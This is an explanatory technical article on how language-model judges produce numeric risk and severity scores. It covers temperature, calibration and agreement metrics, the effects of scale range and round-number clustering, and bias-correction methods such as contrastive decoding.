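# Numeric risk scores from language models: rating scales, answer parsing and step-by-step reasoning

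## What a numeric risk score is and how its quality is measured

A numeric risk score is a number within fixed limits that a language model gives to an item, such as a chat message, a patient record or a step that a software agent is about to take. A model used this way is called a judge. A program compares the score with a threshold, then blocks the item, lets it through or refers it to a person. This takes little time or money to set up, since a developer can change the judging criteria by rewriting a prompt. How much to rely on the score depends on what it means and which of several different tests it has passed.

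The operator of a chat service might prompt a judge model to rate every message from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and send messages rated 7 or above to a human reviewer. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar real tool, from the AI company Anthropic, that measures how often models misbehave. Its judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as a case of the behaviour being measured.

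A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a raw value, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. For example, after the judge has read a message and written "Score:", its next-token distribution might put 0.55 on "7", 0.25 on "8", 0.15 on "6" and 0.05 on "5". Programming interfaces usually report the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, so the "7" would appear as −0.60.

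The program then draws one token from the distribution. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draw is. With logits $z_i$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. In the example, the message reaches the reviewer if the sampled score is 7 or 8, which happens 80% of the time at temperature 1, about 94% at 0.5 and about 67% at 2. Near zero, the program picks 7 every time. So at temperature 1, the same judge with the same prompt fails to send the message to the reviewer one time in five.

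The prompt can ask for the number at once (direct scoring) or ask the judge to write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting), which newer reasoning models do by default. The next-token distribution depends on this reasoning, so the probabilities of "6", "7" and "8" after several paragraphs of argument may be very different from those before it. A program called a parser can then extract the stated score from the written answer, or the developer can compute a token-read score from the distribution itself, for instance by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

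### Three things the number can mean

A severity rating places an item on an ordered scale of how bad it is. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, uses GPT-4o to rate severity from 0 to 10: 0 for benign requests, 1 to 3 for minor and reversible harm, 4 to 6 for harm that is irreversible but not lethal, and 7 to 10 for lethal or catastrophic consequences. These ratings are not probabilities, and the scale has no unit, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad.

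A risk probability is the chance that an item belongs to the harmful class, or that some event will happen. Stated confidence is the number a model writes for the probability that its own answer is right.

Severity, risk probability and confidence in a label can be very different numbers for the same message. Suppose a chemistry question most likely comes from a student, but the conversation suggests a 20% chance that it is part of a plan to poison people. The severity is 10 if the plan is real, the risk probability is 20%, and a judge that labels the message harmless should be 80% confident in that label. A judge asked to "rate the risk of this message" could reasonably answer with any of these numbers.

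A second message calls another user an idiot. Its harm is certain but trivial, with a severity of 2 and a probability of 100%. Multiplying severity by probability gives both messages a score of 2, far below the threshold of 7, although few moderators would want to treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, made this objection to the formula "risk is probability times consequence". They defined risk as a set of triplets, each holding a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. With many scenarios, the formula gives the mean of a curve of possible damage, whereas they considered the whole curve to be the risk.

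Multiplying probability by damage is useful when damage is measured in real units. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives the engineering version, an expected loss in euros per year. Minimising this makes sense for someone who bears many such losses and cares about the total. A severity rating of 10 has no real unit, so multiplying it by 20% gives a result that depends on how the scale's author happened to space the ratings.

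This problem is common in rating schemes for AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a provider that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, and criticizes it for not explaining where the component scores come from. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, which would produce that range, a 16 may be a likely catastrophe that is easy to spot or an unlikely one that is hard to spot. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a prompt that first collects separate scores for likelihood and severity, then combines them by rule into a safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7. One rule gives a safety score of 2 to 3 if likelihood reaches 5 *or* severity reaches 6. The insult and the poisoning can therefore still fall in the same band, though anyone who keeps the component scores can tell them apart.

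Google's *Safety and content filters* for its Gemini models give separate scores for the probability that content is harmful and for its severity. A sample response in the documentation has a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of 0.43. One programming interface uses both scores by default to decide what to block, while the web console and another interface, the Gemini API, use probability alone. In its guide to the Gemini API, Google warns that content with a low probability of being unsafe can still be severe.

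Some papers treat the probability that a response is harmful and the severity of the harm as one quantity. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) averages the probabilities with which several judges call a response harmful, and treats a higher average as meaning a more harmful response. A mild insult that every judge recognises as harmful would therefore score higher than an ambiguous request for poison.

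### Probabilities in words and probabilities in tokens

When a score is a probability, it also matters where that probability comes from. In an early comparison, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) asked GPT-3 arithmetic questions and compared three sources for the probability that its answer was right. The first was the confidence the model wrote as text, such as "61%". The second was the probability the model had given to the tokens of its own answer. The third was the probability of the token "True" after a true-or-false question was added to the answer.

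They argued for the written kind on the grounds that token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording. If a claim has twenty good paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the model is certain of the claim. A judge that answers with a single digit mostly avoids this problem, but its token probabilities can still be misread. The 0.55 on "7" in the example above is the chance that the judge will write a 7, not the chance that the message is harmful or a measure of how severe the harm is.

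### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \in \text{harmful}}\ \sum_{j \in \text{harmless}} \left[\mathbf{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(s_i = s_j)\right]$$

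Here $s$ is a score, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless items, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. When the reference is a graded rating, researchers use the Spearman correlation, which is the correlation between the ranks of the two sets of scores. Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with their scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score changes neither.

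Calibration is about the values themselves. Among all items to which a judge gives probability $p$, a share $p$ should turn out harmful. In the illustration of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a hundred predictions at 0.8 should include eighty correct ones. Since few items share exactly the same score, the standard summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the $n$ items into bins $B_m$ by score and compares averages:

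$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{mean score in } B_m\,\bigr|$$

Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not alone reveal whether a model was overconfident or underconfident, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out. A more serious problem is that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated yet useless for picking out items. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) note that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if it gives every item the base rate, the overall share of positives.

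The Brier score partly repairs this. It is the mean squared distance between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A well-calibrated judge still pays for hedging, because the score combines calibration error with what Lin and colleagues call sharpness.

Their results show how much the measures can disagree. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, then tested it on other arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for the probability of the answer's tokens and 0.337 for the probability of the "True" token. On multiplication and division the order reversed, with 0.155 for stated confidence and 0.104 and 0.117 for the two token probabilities. A constant guess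 had about the same Brier score there as stated confidence (0.153) and less than half the binned calibration error (0.085 against 0.190). GPT-3 doing arithmetic is very different from a current model judging chat messages, so these results are weak evidence about whether stated confidence or token probabilities work better for that task. The constant guess did well because of how the measures work, so the same thing will happen with any model.

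A severity rating such as 7 out of 10 cannot be well or badly calibrated until somebody maps it to a probability, and dividing by ten is not such a mapping. Authors also use "calibrated" for other qualities. *PRECISE* (2026) uses it for discrimination, describing an ideally calibrated judge of search results as one that scores all relevant items near 1 and all irrelevant ones near 0. Gupta and colleagues use it for agreement with human scores.

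### Consistency and agreement with people

Consistency is how far the same judge gives the same item the same score when asked again. One can count exact repeats, or take the standard deviation over several runs, as Gupta and colleagues did with five judgments of each of 50 transcripts. Krippendorff's alpha puts the disagreement in proportion:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between scores of the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to items at random. For numeric ratings, both are usually averages of squared differences. Alpha is 1 when the runs are identical and 0 when agreement is at chance level, and it can be negative when disagreement is systematic. The same formula can be used to compare different raters.

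A high correlation with human ratings is not enough when a judge's scores will be compared with a fixed threshold. Suppose people rate four messages 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the judge rates them 4, 6, 8 and 10. Both rank the messages in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But with a threshold of 7, the people's ratings would send one message to the reviewer and the judge's would send two. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a study of human ratings, explains that choosing the highest and lowest items requires only a shared order, while selecting items above a preset score requires absolute agreement.

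The simplest measure of absolute agreement is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the human one. It is 2 points in this example. Dividing by the width of the scale, here 9, gives 0.22, which allows comparison between scales. A more elaborate measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the absolute-agreement version for a single rater:

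$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The three variances measure how much scores differ between items, how much they differ between raters, and how much variation is left over. For the four messages they are about 6.67, 2 and 0, so the ICC is 0.77. A second version, ICC(C,1), ignores constant shifts between raters and equals 1 here. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reading the two together, since a gap between them indicates a systematic bias. Statisticians call the second version the "consistency" ICC, but it doesn't measure whether the same judge gives the same score when asked twice.

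Because the ICC is a ratio, it also depends on how varied the items are. Two raters who never differ by more than a point can have a poor ICC on a batch of nearly identical messages. Similarly, when most items get the same yes-or-no label, raters can often agree by chance. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had a model rate the severity of harm in 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, counted ratings of 2 or more as harmful, and compared the results with two experts' verdicts. Raw agreement was 78% to 87%, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 64% to 80%, so the paper's phrase "strong alignment" seems generous.

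### Recall when false alarms must be rare

An average over all thresholds doesn't show how many errors a judge makes at any one threshold. If a service handles a million harmless messages a day, a false positive rate of 10% means 100,000 needless reviews a day. Recall at a fixed false positive rate measures how many harmful items the judge catches while false positives stay under a set limit. For example, recall at 1% false positives is the share of harmful items that score above a threshold set so that at most 1% of harmless items exceed it.

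Recall can fall sharply when few false positives are allowed. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama-3-8B model that they had fine-tuned to reason before judging whether text was unsafe. They used the probability of "Unsafe", read from the model's token probabilities, as the score. Averaged over nine test sets, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe items at the default threshold of 0.5, with a false positive rate of 15.3%. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 13.8%. On HarmBench, one of the nine sets, recall fell from 89.0% to zero.

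### Eight messages and three judges

The table below has eight messages, two of them harmful, and three imaginary judges that each give a risk probability twice.

| Message | Harmful? | Judge A, run 1 | Judge A, run 2 | Judge B, both runs | Judge C, both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | no | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
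| 4 | no | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 5 | no | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 6 | no | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 7 | no | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 8 | no | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The next table scores the first run, except in its last two rows, which compare the runs. ECE uses five bins of width 0.2, each including its upper edge. With only six harmless messages, a 1% limit on the false positive rate allows no false positives.

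| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| ECE | 0.581 | 0.000 | 0.525 |
| Brier score | 0.425 | 0.188 | 0.510 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Same score in both runs | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.29 | undefined | 1.00 |

Judge A ranks every harmful message above every harmless one in both runs, but has the worst calibration of the three. Judge B gives every message the base rate of 25%. It has no calibration error and the best Brier score, but its identical scores don't help a reviewer decide which message to open first. Its alpha is undefined because, with no variation in scores, the expected disagreement it divides by is zero. Judge C gives the same scores in both runs and ranks messages worse than chance, yet its ECE is lower than Judge A's.

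Judge A is the right choice for the reviewer, because a correction fitted on labelled messages could lower its probabilities without changing the order of the messages. Until that is done, a fixed threshold is unreliable. At a threshold of 0.7, Judge A sends all eight messages to the reviewer in the first run and one in the second.

Changing one score would also be enough to undo the first run's perfect recall. If message 3, which is harmless, had scored 0.97 instead of 0.80, AUROC would fall from 1.00 to 0.83, and recall at 1% false positives would fall from 100% to zero.

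## How the range of the scale changes the ratings

An operator can ask a judge to rate messages from 1 to 10, 0 to 5 or 0 to 100. The number of allowed values depends on the range and on whether the judge may use fractions. A 0–5 scale has six values if the judge must use whole numbers, but 51 if it may add one decimal place. In practice, the judge might use far fewer values than the scale allows.

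It is natural to assume that the range is only a label. On this view, the judge has a single estimate $x$ between 0 and 1 of how harmful a message is, and writes it on whatever scale from $l$ to $u$ the prompt sets:

$$s = l + x\,(u - l), \quad \text{rounded to the nearest allowed value}$$

Ratings depend on the range of the scale in ways that neither conversion between scales nor rounding explains. To compare ranges, researchers convert a rating $s$ on a scale from $l$ to $u$ into $(s-l)/(u-l)$. A 7 on the 1–10 scale becomes 0.67, which corresponds to 67 on the 0–100 scale. If conversion and rounding explained all the differences, an operator could convert a threshold of 7 in the same way, and moving a 1–5 scale to 2–6 would only add one point to every rating.

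### The same items on three ranges

Li and colleagues tested the assumption by having six judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-7B) rate 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The benchmark closest to a risk rating was ToxiGen, where the judges rated the toxicity of statements about social groups. They also rated decisions in moral dilemmas (MoralChoice), the similarity of sentence pairs (STS-B), the truthfulness of answers (TruthfulQA), and the quality of chatbot answers (MT-Bench) and news summaries (SummEval). The judges gave their scores without reasoning first.

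The researchers converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1, treated each judge's three ratings of an item as if they came from three raters, and computed the intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement. The ICC averaged 0.949 across judges on ToxiGen and 0.958 on MoralChoice, so the range made little difference there. On MT-Bench it averaged only 0.740. Mistral-7B, the smallest judge, had an ICC of 0.972 on ToxiGen and 0.479 on MT-Bench. The range seems to matter most when the criteria are vague, as they are for the overall quality of a chatbot's answer.

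Some of this disagreement is probably sampling noise, because the judges ran at temperature 1, where two runs on the same range would also differ. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) accounts for this noise. It reverses which end of the scale means "good", converts the ratings back, and compares the resulting disagreement with the disagreement between repeated runs on an unchanged scale.

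Li and colleagues then tested which range brings the judges' ratings closest to people's. Twelve graduate students rated 150 items, 25 from each benchmark, on all three ranges, with about a week or more between sessions on the same benchmark. The table gives the ICC between the students' mean rating and the judges' mean rating.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
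| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 range had the best overall agreement and the smallest mean absolute error, at 11.1% of the width of the scale, compared with 12.2% for 0–10 and 11.5% for 0–100. On ToxiGen, the errors were 13.0% for 0–5, 14.7% for 0–10 and 15.2% for 0–100. But the 0–100 range was best for sentence similarity, and the 0–10 range, though worst overall, was best for chatbot answers.

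These differences are small given the number of items. By a standard approximation, an ICC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02 with 150 items and about 0.05 with 25. Rating the same items on every range removes some of this noise, but the overall lead of 0–5 over 0–100 could still easily be due to chance, and so could its lead on ToxiGen. The lead over 0–10 is more convincing.

Students and judges agreed more on 0–5 than on 0–10, but the difference may have as much to do with the students as with the judges, since both groups rated on all three ranges. The ICC between the male students and the judges fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10, while for the female students it fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The judges agreed with each other slightly better on 0–10 than on the other two ranges. The six male students agreed with each other less on 0–10, with an ICC of 0.836 against 0.904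 on 0–5 and 0.898 on 0–100. The six female students agreed with each other about equally on 0–10 and 0–5. Twelve graduate students are too few to show that 0–10 is a bad range for language models.

Agreement with the students depended more on the choice of judge than on the choice of range. On 0–5, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.816 with the students and Mistral-7B had 0.596. The largest gap between ranges for any one judge was 0.072, for DeepSeek-V3.2. Two of the six judges, Gemini and Mistral-7B, had their highest ICC on 0–100, though Gemini's was only 0.002 higher than on its next-best range.

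Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison with Llama and Gemini at four temperatures, and concluded that the order of the ranges was fairly stable. But Gemini's agreement on the 0–100 scale was 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.784 at a temperature of 1, a larger difference than any judge showed between ranges in the main comparison.

Li and colleagues let both people and judges use fractions on every range. The prompt for MT-Bench allows one decimal place, the prompt for SummEval gives 3.5 as an example, and the prompt for ToxiGen specifies only "a single number". The study therefore compares numeric ranges, and is not evidence that six whole numbers work better than eleven or 101. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) justifies its own 0–5 scale by citing recent work that found it to be the "best-aligned discrete scale", a description that fits Li and colleagues' result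 except that their scale allowed fractions.

### Clustering on round numbers

A 0–100 scale allows 101 whole numbers, but models use few of them. Dai and Wang (2026) studied this in *Beyond 0–100* by having six models, run at temperature zero, answer about 3,100 questions and rate their confidence after each answer. The questions covered multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and topics that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each rating was a whole number from the lower end of the scale (no confidence) to the upper end (absolute certainty).

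| Model | Commonest value | Its share of answers | Share of the three commonest values | Different values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |

Nearly all of these numbers were round. Multiples of five made up 94.2% of GPT-5.2's answers, though they are only 21 of the 101 allowed values. Justified confidence does not fully explain the clustering, because GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it answered 95, and Gemini was right 79% of the time when it answered 100.

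Earlier models did the same when they rated text written by others. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated summaries from 1 to 100. Most scores fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers, especially 90 and 95. In *CBEval* (2024), a model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. The grades also clustered at multiples of five, but the most common was 65. These peaks differ between tasks and models, so an operator can't use one model's scores to predict which scores another will give most often.

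For a risk score, clustering matters most near the threshold. If a judge scores a third of all messages at 85, moving the threshold from 85 to 86 cancels the alarms for all of them, while moving it from 86 to 89 may change nothing. Scores can also cluster in the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines models that avoid the ends of a clinical rating scale, and points out that errors at the extremes have disproportionate consequences in screening. A patient who should get the top score may be rated below the cut-off for treatment.

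### How many whole numbers to allow

Since models use so few values, a shorter scale might lose nothing. Dai and Wang compared five whole-number ranges: 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100. They added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B, for this comparison. Accuracy on the questions changed by less than one percentage point between ranges, so better or worse answers do not explain any change in the quality of the confidence scores.

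Their main measure, meta-d′, comes from psychology. It tells how well a model's high and low confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The researcher first picks a cut-off for "high confidence", then counts how often right answers exceed it (the hit rate $H$) and how often wrong answers do (the false alarm rate $F$). The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate into a position on a standard normal curve, and meta-d′ is the distance between them:

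$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Suppose a model has high confidence in 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The two positions are 1.28 and −0.25, so meta-d′ is 1.53. If both rates were 90%, meta-d′ would be 0, because high confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The paper also divides meta-d′ by a related measure, d′, to adjust for differences in question difficulty. The result is called the M-ratio, and a value of 1 means the confidence scores lose none of the available information.

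| Range | Mean meta-d′ | Mean M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

All seven models did best on the 0–20 scale and worst on 0–5. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the M-ratio slightly for GPT-5.2, from 0.92 to 0.95, and more for LLaMA-4-Maverick, from 0.82 to 0.89. On MMLU, each model's gain stayed the same size at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 1, and GPT-5.2's gain remained after two changes to the prompt's wording. Expected calibration error was also lowest on 0–20 and highest on 0–5 for all six main models.

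The 0–20 range may help because it reduces clustering at round numbers. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 wrote multiples of five for 94.2% of answers on the 0–100 scale and 61.3% on the 0–20 scale, although they make up only about a fifth of the values on the first scale and a quarter on the second. Dai and Wang found the same pattern in the token probabilities of two open-weight models, LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B. They suggest that round numbers are common in answers because such numbers were common in the training text.

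One reason to be careful with these results is the cut-off for high confidence, which the paper sets at 0.9 or 0.95 of the range. Only a 5 exceeds either cut-off on the 0–5 scale, while every whole number from 91 up exceeds the lower one on 0–100. A model with about 90% confidence has to answer 4 or 5 on the 0–5 scale, and only a 5 counts as high confidence. So part of the poor result for 0–5 may come from the cut-off. AUROC, which needs no cut-off, would have been a useful check, but the paper gives it only for 0–100. The calibration errors do not depend on this cut-off and also favour 0–20, which is some reassurance.

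The other reason is that some of the published figures contradict each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78% of questions correctly. It gave a confidence of 100 to 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. So about 65% of its wrong answers and about 69% of its right ones had a confidence of 100. Those wrong answers tie with or outrank every right answer, so even if all the other scores were perfectly ordered, AUROC could be at most about 0.57, but the paper gives 0.79. Averaging over the three sets of questions doesn't explain the discrepancy, since the same calculation gives upper limits of 0.58 to 0.64 for the individual sets. The ranking of the five ranges may still be right, but I would not rely on the exact size of the differences.

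### Raised lower ends and odd ranges

Raising the lower end of a confidence scale can make a model's ratings worse. Dai and Wang kept the upper end at 100 and raised the lower end from 0 to 20, 40 and 60, telling the model each time that the lower end meant no confidence at all. A model that was half sure could therefore still say so on the 60–100 scale by writing 80. Raising the lower end to 20 made no significant difference, but at 60 all six models did much worse. GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43.

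The models did not spread their answers over the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's confidence scores covered about 12 points on the 0–100 scale and about 3 on the 60–100 scale. The fixed cut-off probably also contributes to the worse results here, because a 95 is 95% of the way up the 0–100 scale but only 87.5% of the way up the 60–100 scale, so it no longer counts as high confidence.

Dai and Wang also tried unusual ranges. On 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79, between 68.5% and 82.6% of answers were still multiples of five, and the M-ratio fell by 0.06 to 0.10. On the narrow range 3–38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of answers, depending on the model, lay outside the range by more than 5% of its width. Even changing the range from 0–100 to 0–97 lowered the M-ratio by 0.02 for every model. Dai and Wang take this to mean that the number 100 itself is a strong attractor for confidence scores.

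These results are a reason to avoid copying scales that start well above zero into a prompt. An operator is unlikely to choose 3–38 on purpose, but scales of this kind are fairly common in older rating schemes, such as school grades where anything below 60 is a fail.

### Why 0–5 came first in one study and last in the other

Li and colleagues got their best overall result with a 0–5 scale, and Dai and Wang got their worst with the same range. The most important difference is that Li and colleagues allowed fractions. With one decimal place, their scale has 51 values, more than twice as many as the 0–20 scale that worked best for Dai and Wang. Dai and Wang's 0–5 scale has six values, so a judge could in principle do well on the first 0–5 scale and badly on the second.

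The studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues measured how close the judges' numbers were to the average rating from twelve people. Dai and Wang used no human ratings and measured whether models' confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Confidence scores from capable models also cluster near the top of the scale, so most of the useful distinctions are between values such as 85%, 90% and 95%. On a scale from 0 to 5, these all become 4 or 5. Toxicity ratings can range from harmless to extreme, and a short scale loses less information when the items are spread out.

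For a severity rating, Li and colleagues' toxicity task is the better guide, and a 0–5 scale is a reasonable first choice, particularly if the prompt describes each level and allows a decimal place. For a risk probability, I think the confidence experiments are more relevant, although neither study tested this. In a service where most messages are harmless, most risk probabilities will cluster near zero, just as confidence scores cluster near 100. Probabilities of 2% and 8% both round to 0 on a 0–5 scale of whole numbers, but they become 0 and 2 on a 0–20 scale. A coarse scale also limits the choice of thresholds.

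Research on human raters gives some support for avoiding very short scales. Preston and Colman, in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, on scales with 2 to 11 categories and on a 101-point scale. Scales with two, three or four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and discrimination, and results improved up to about seven points. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz, in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories* (2008), recommend four to seven categories because they found little gain beyond seven. They also warn against offering more options than people can tell apart. Dai and Wang contrast these figures with the 21 values of their best scale, and argue that people are limited by effort and fatigue, while models are limited by how they tend to use number tokens.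 The comparison is loose, since people rating a restaurant are not estimating the chance that they are wrong, but it suggests that a scale borrowed from a human questionnaire needs to be tested again before it is used with a model.

### The same five points under different numbers

All the comparisons so far changed the width of the scale or the number of values. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed only the numbers used as labels. Small Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models rated the coherence of news summaries on a five-point scale numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. The summaries came from SummEval, which has 1,600 summaries with human ratings.

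On the 2–6 scale, the Llama judges with 3 and 8 billion parameters mostly wrote 4, the middle of the scale, while the Qwen judges with 3 and 7 billion mostly wrote 2, the worst rating. On the 0–4 scale, the token "2" again had the highest logit for these Qwen judges, even though 2 is the middle rating there and human raters most often gave a 3.

Some of the Qwen judges' 2s on the 2–6 scale may be parsing failures, because Fujinuma's parser recorded the lowest possible score when it could not read one. The logits on 0–4 come directly from the model, so they do not have this problem.

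Changing the labels also changed how well the judges ranked the summaries. The table gives each judge's Spearman correlation with human ratings, first without and then with a correction explained below.

| Scale | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, corrected with 1B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 14B, corrected with 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.384 | 0.363 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1–5 | 0.309 | 0.390 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2–6 | 0.257 | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
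| 3–7 | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.398 |
| Mean | 0.344 | 0.375 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

For Qwen 14B, renumbering the scale from 1–5 to 2–6 reduced the correlation from 0.468 to 0.313. Llama 8B did best on a 3–7 scale, so the familiar 1–5 is not always the safest choice. These results come from small models judging summaries. Larger models may be less affected, since the Qwen judges' bias toward "2" weakened as size increased, though it was still present at 14 billion parameters.

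Alignment training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, may be part of the cause. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after this training and found that it increased their tendency to give certain scores too often. Of the three remedies they tried, changing the score range worked better than changing the temperature or correcting the distribution of scores, but their only way to find a good range was to try several.

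### Correcting for favourite numbers

Fujinuma's correction uses a second, smaller model from the same family. The method, contrastive decoding, assumes that both models have similar favourite numbers but that the larger one is better at judging summaries. Subtracting part of the smaller model's log-probabilities should then remove the shared bias and leave the judgement. For each possible score, the program computes

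$$\log p_{\text{main}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{assistant}}$$

and picks the score with the highest result. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the main model gives a probability of 0.5 to "4" and 0.4 to "5", while the assistant gives 0.7 to "4" and 0.1 to "5". With $\lambda = 0.5$, the results are −0.51 for "4" and 0.24 for "5", so the score changes from 4 to 5. The large model found "5" much more likely than the small one did, which the method treats as evidence about the summary.

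On average, the correction raised the Spearman correlation by 9% for Llama 8B and 11.7% for Qwen 14B. It helped most on 2–6, the worst scale for both judges. It slightly lowered Llama 8B's correlation on 0–4 and 3–7, where the judge had done well without it. The choice of assistant also matters. With Qwen 7B in place of Qwen 3B, the correlation for Qwen 14B on the 1–5 scale was only 0.282. A larger assistant gets more judgements right, and the subtraction removes those too.

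Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure the bias without a second model. They ask the judge for a random whole number within the score range, using ten differently worded prompts, and average the probabilities it gives to each number. A model without favourites would give all of them the same probability. For each number $y$, the correction is the logarithm of that equal probability $U(y)$ minus the logarithm of the observed one:

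$$B(y) = \log U(y) - \log P_{\text{random}}(y)$$

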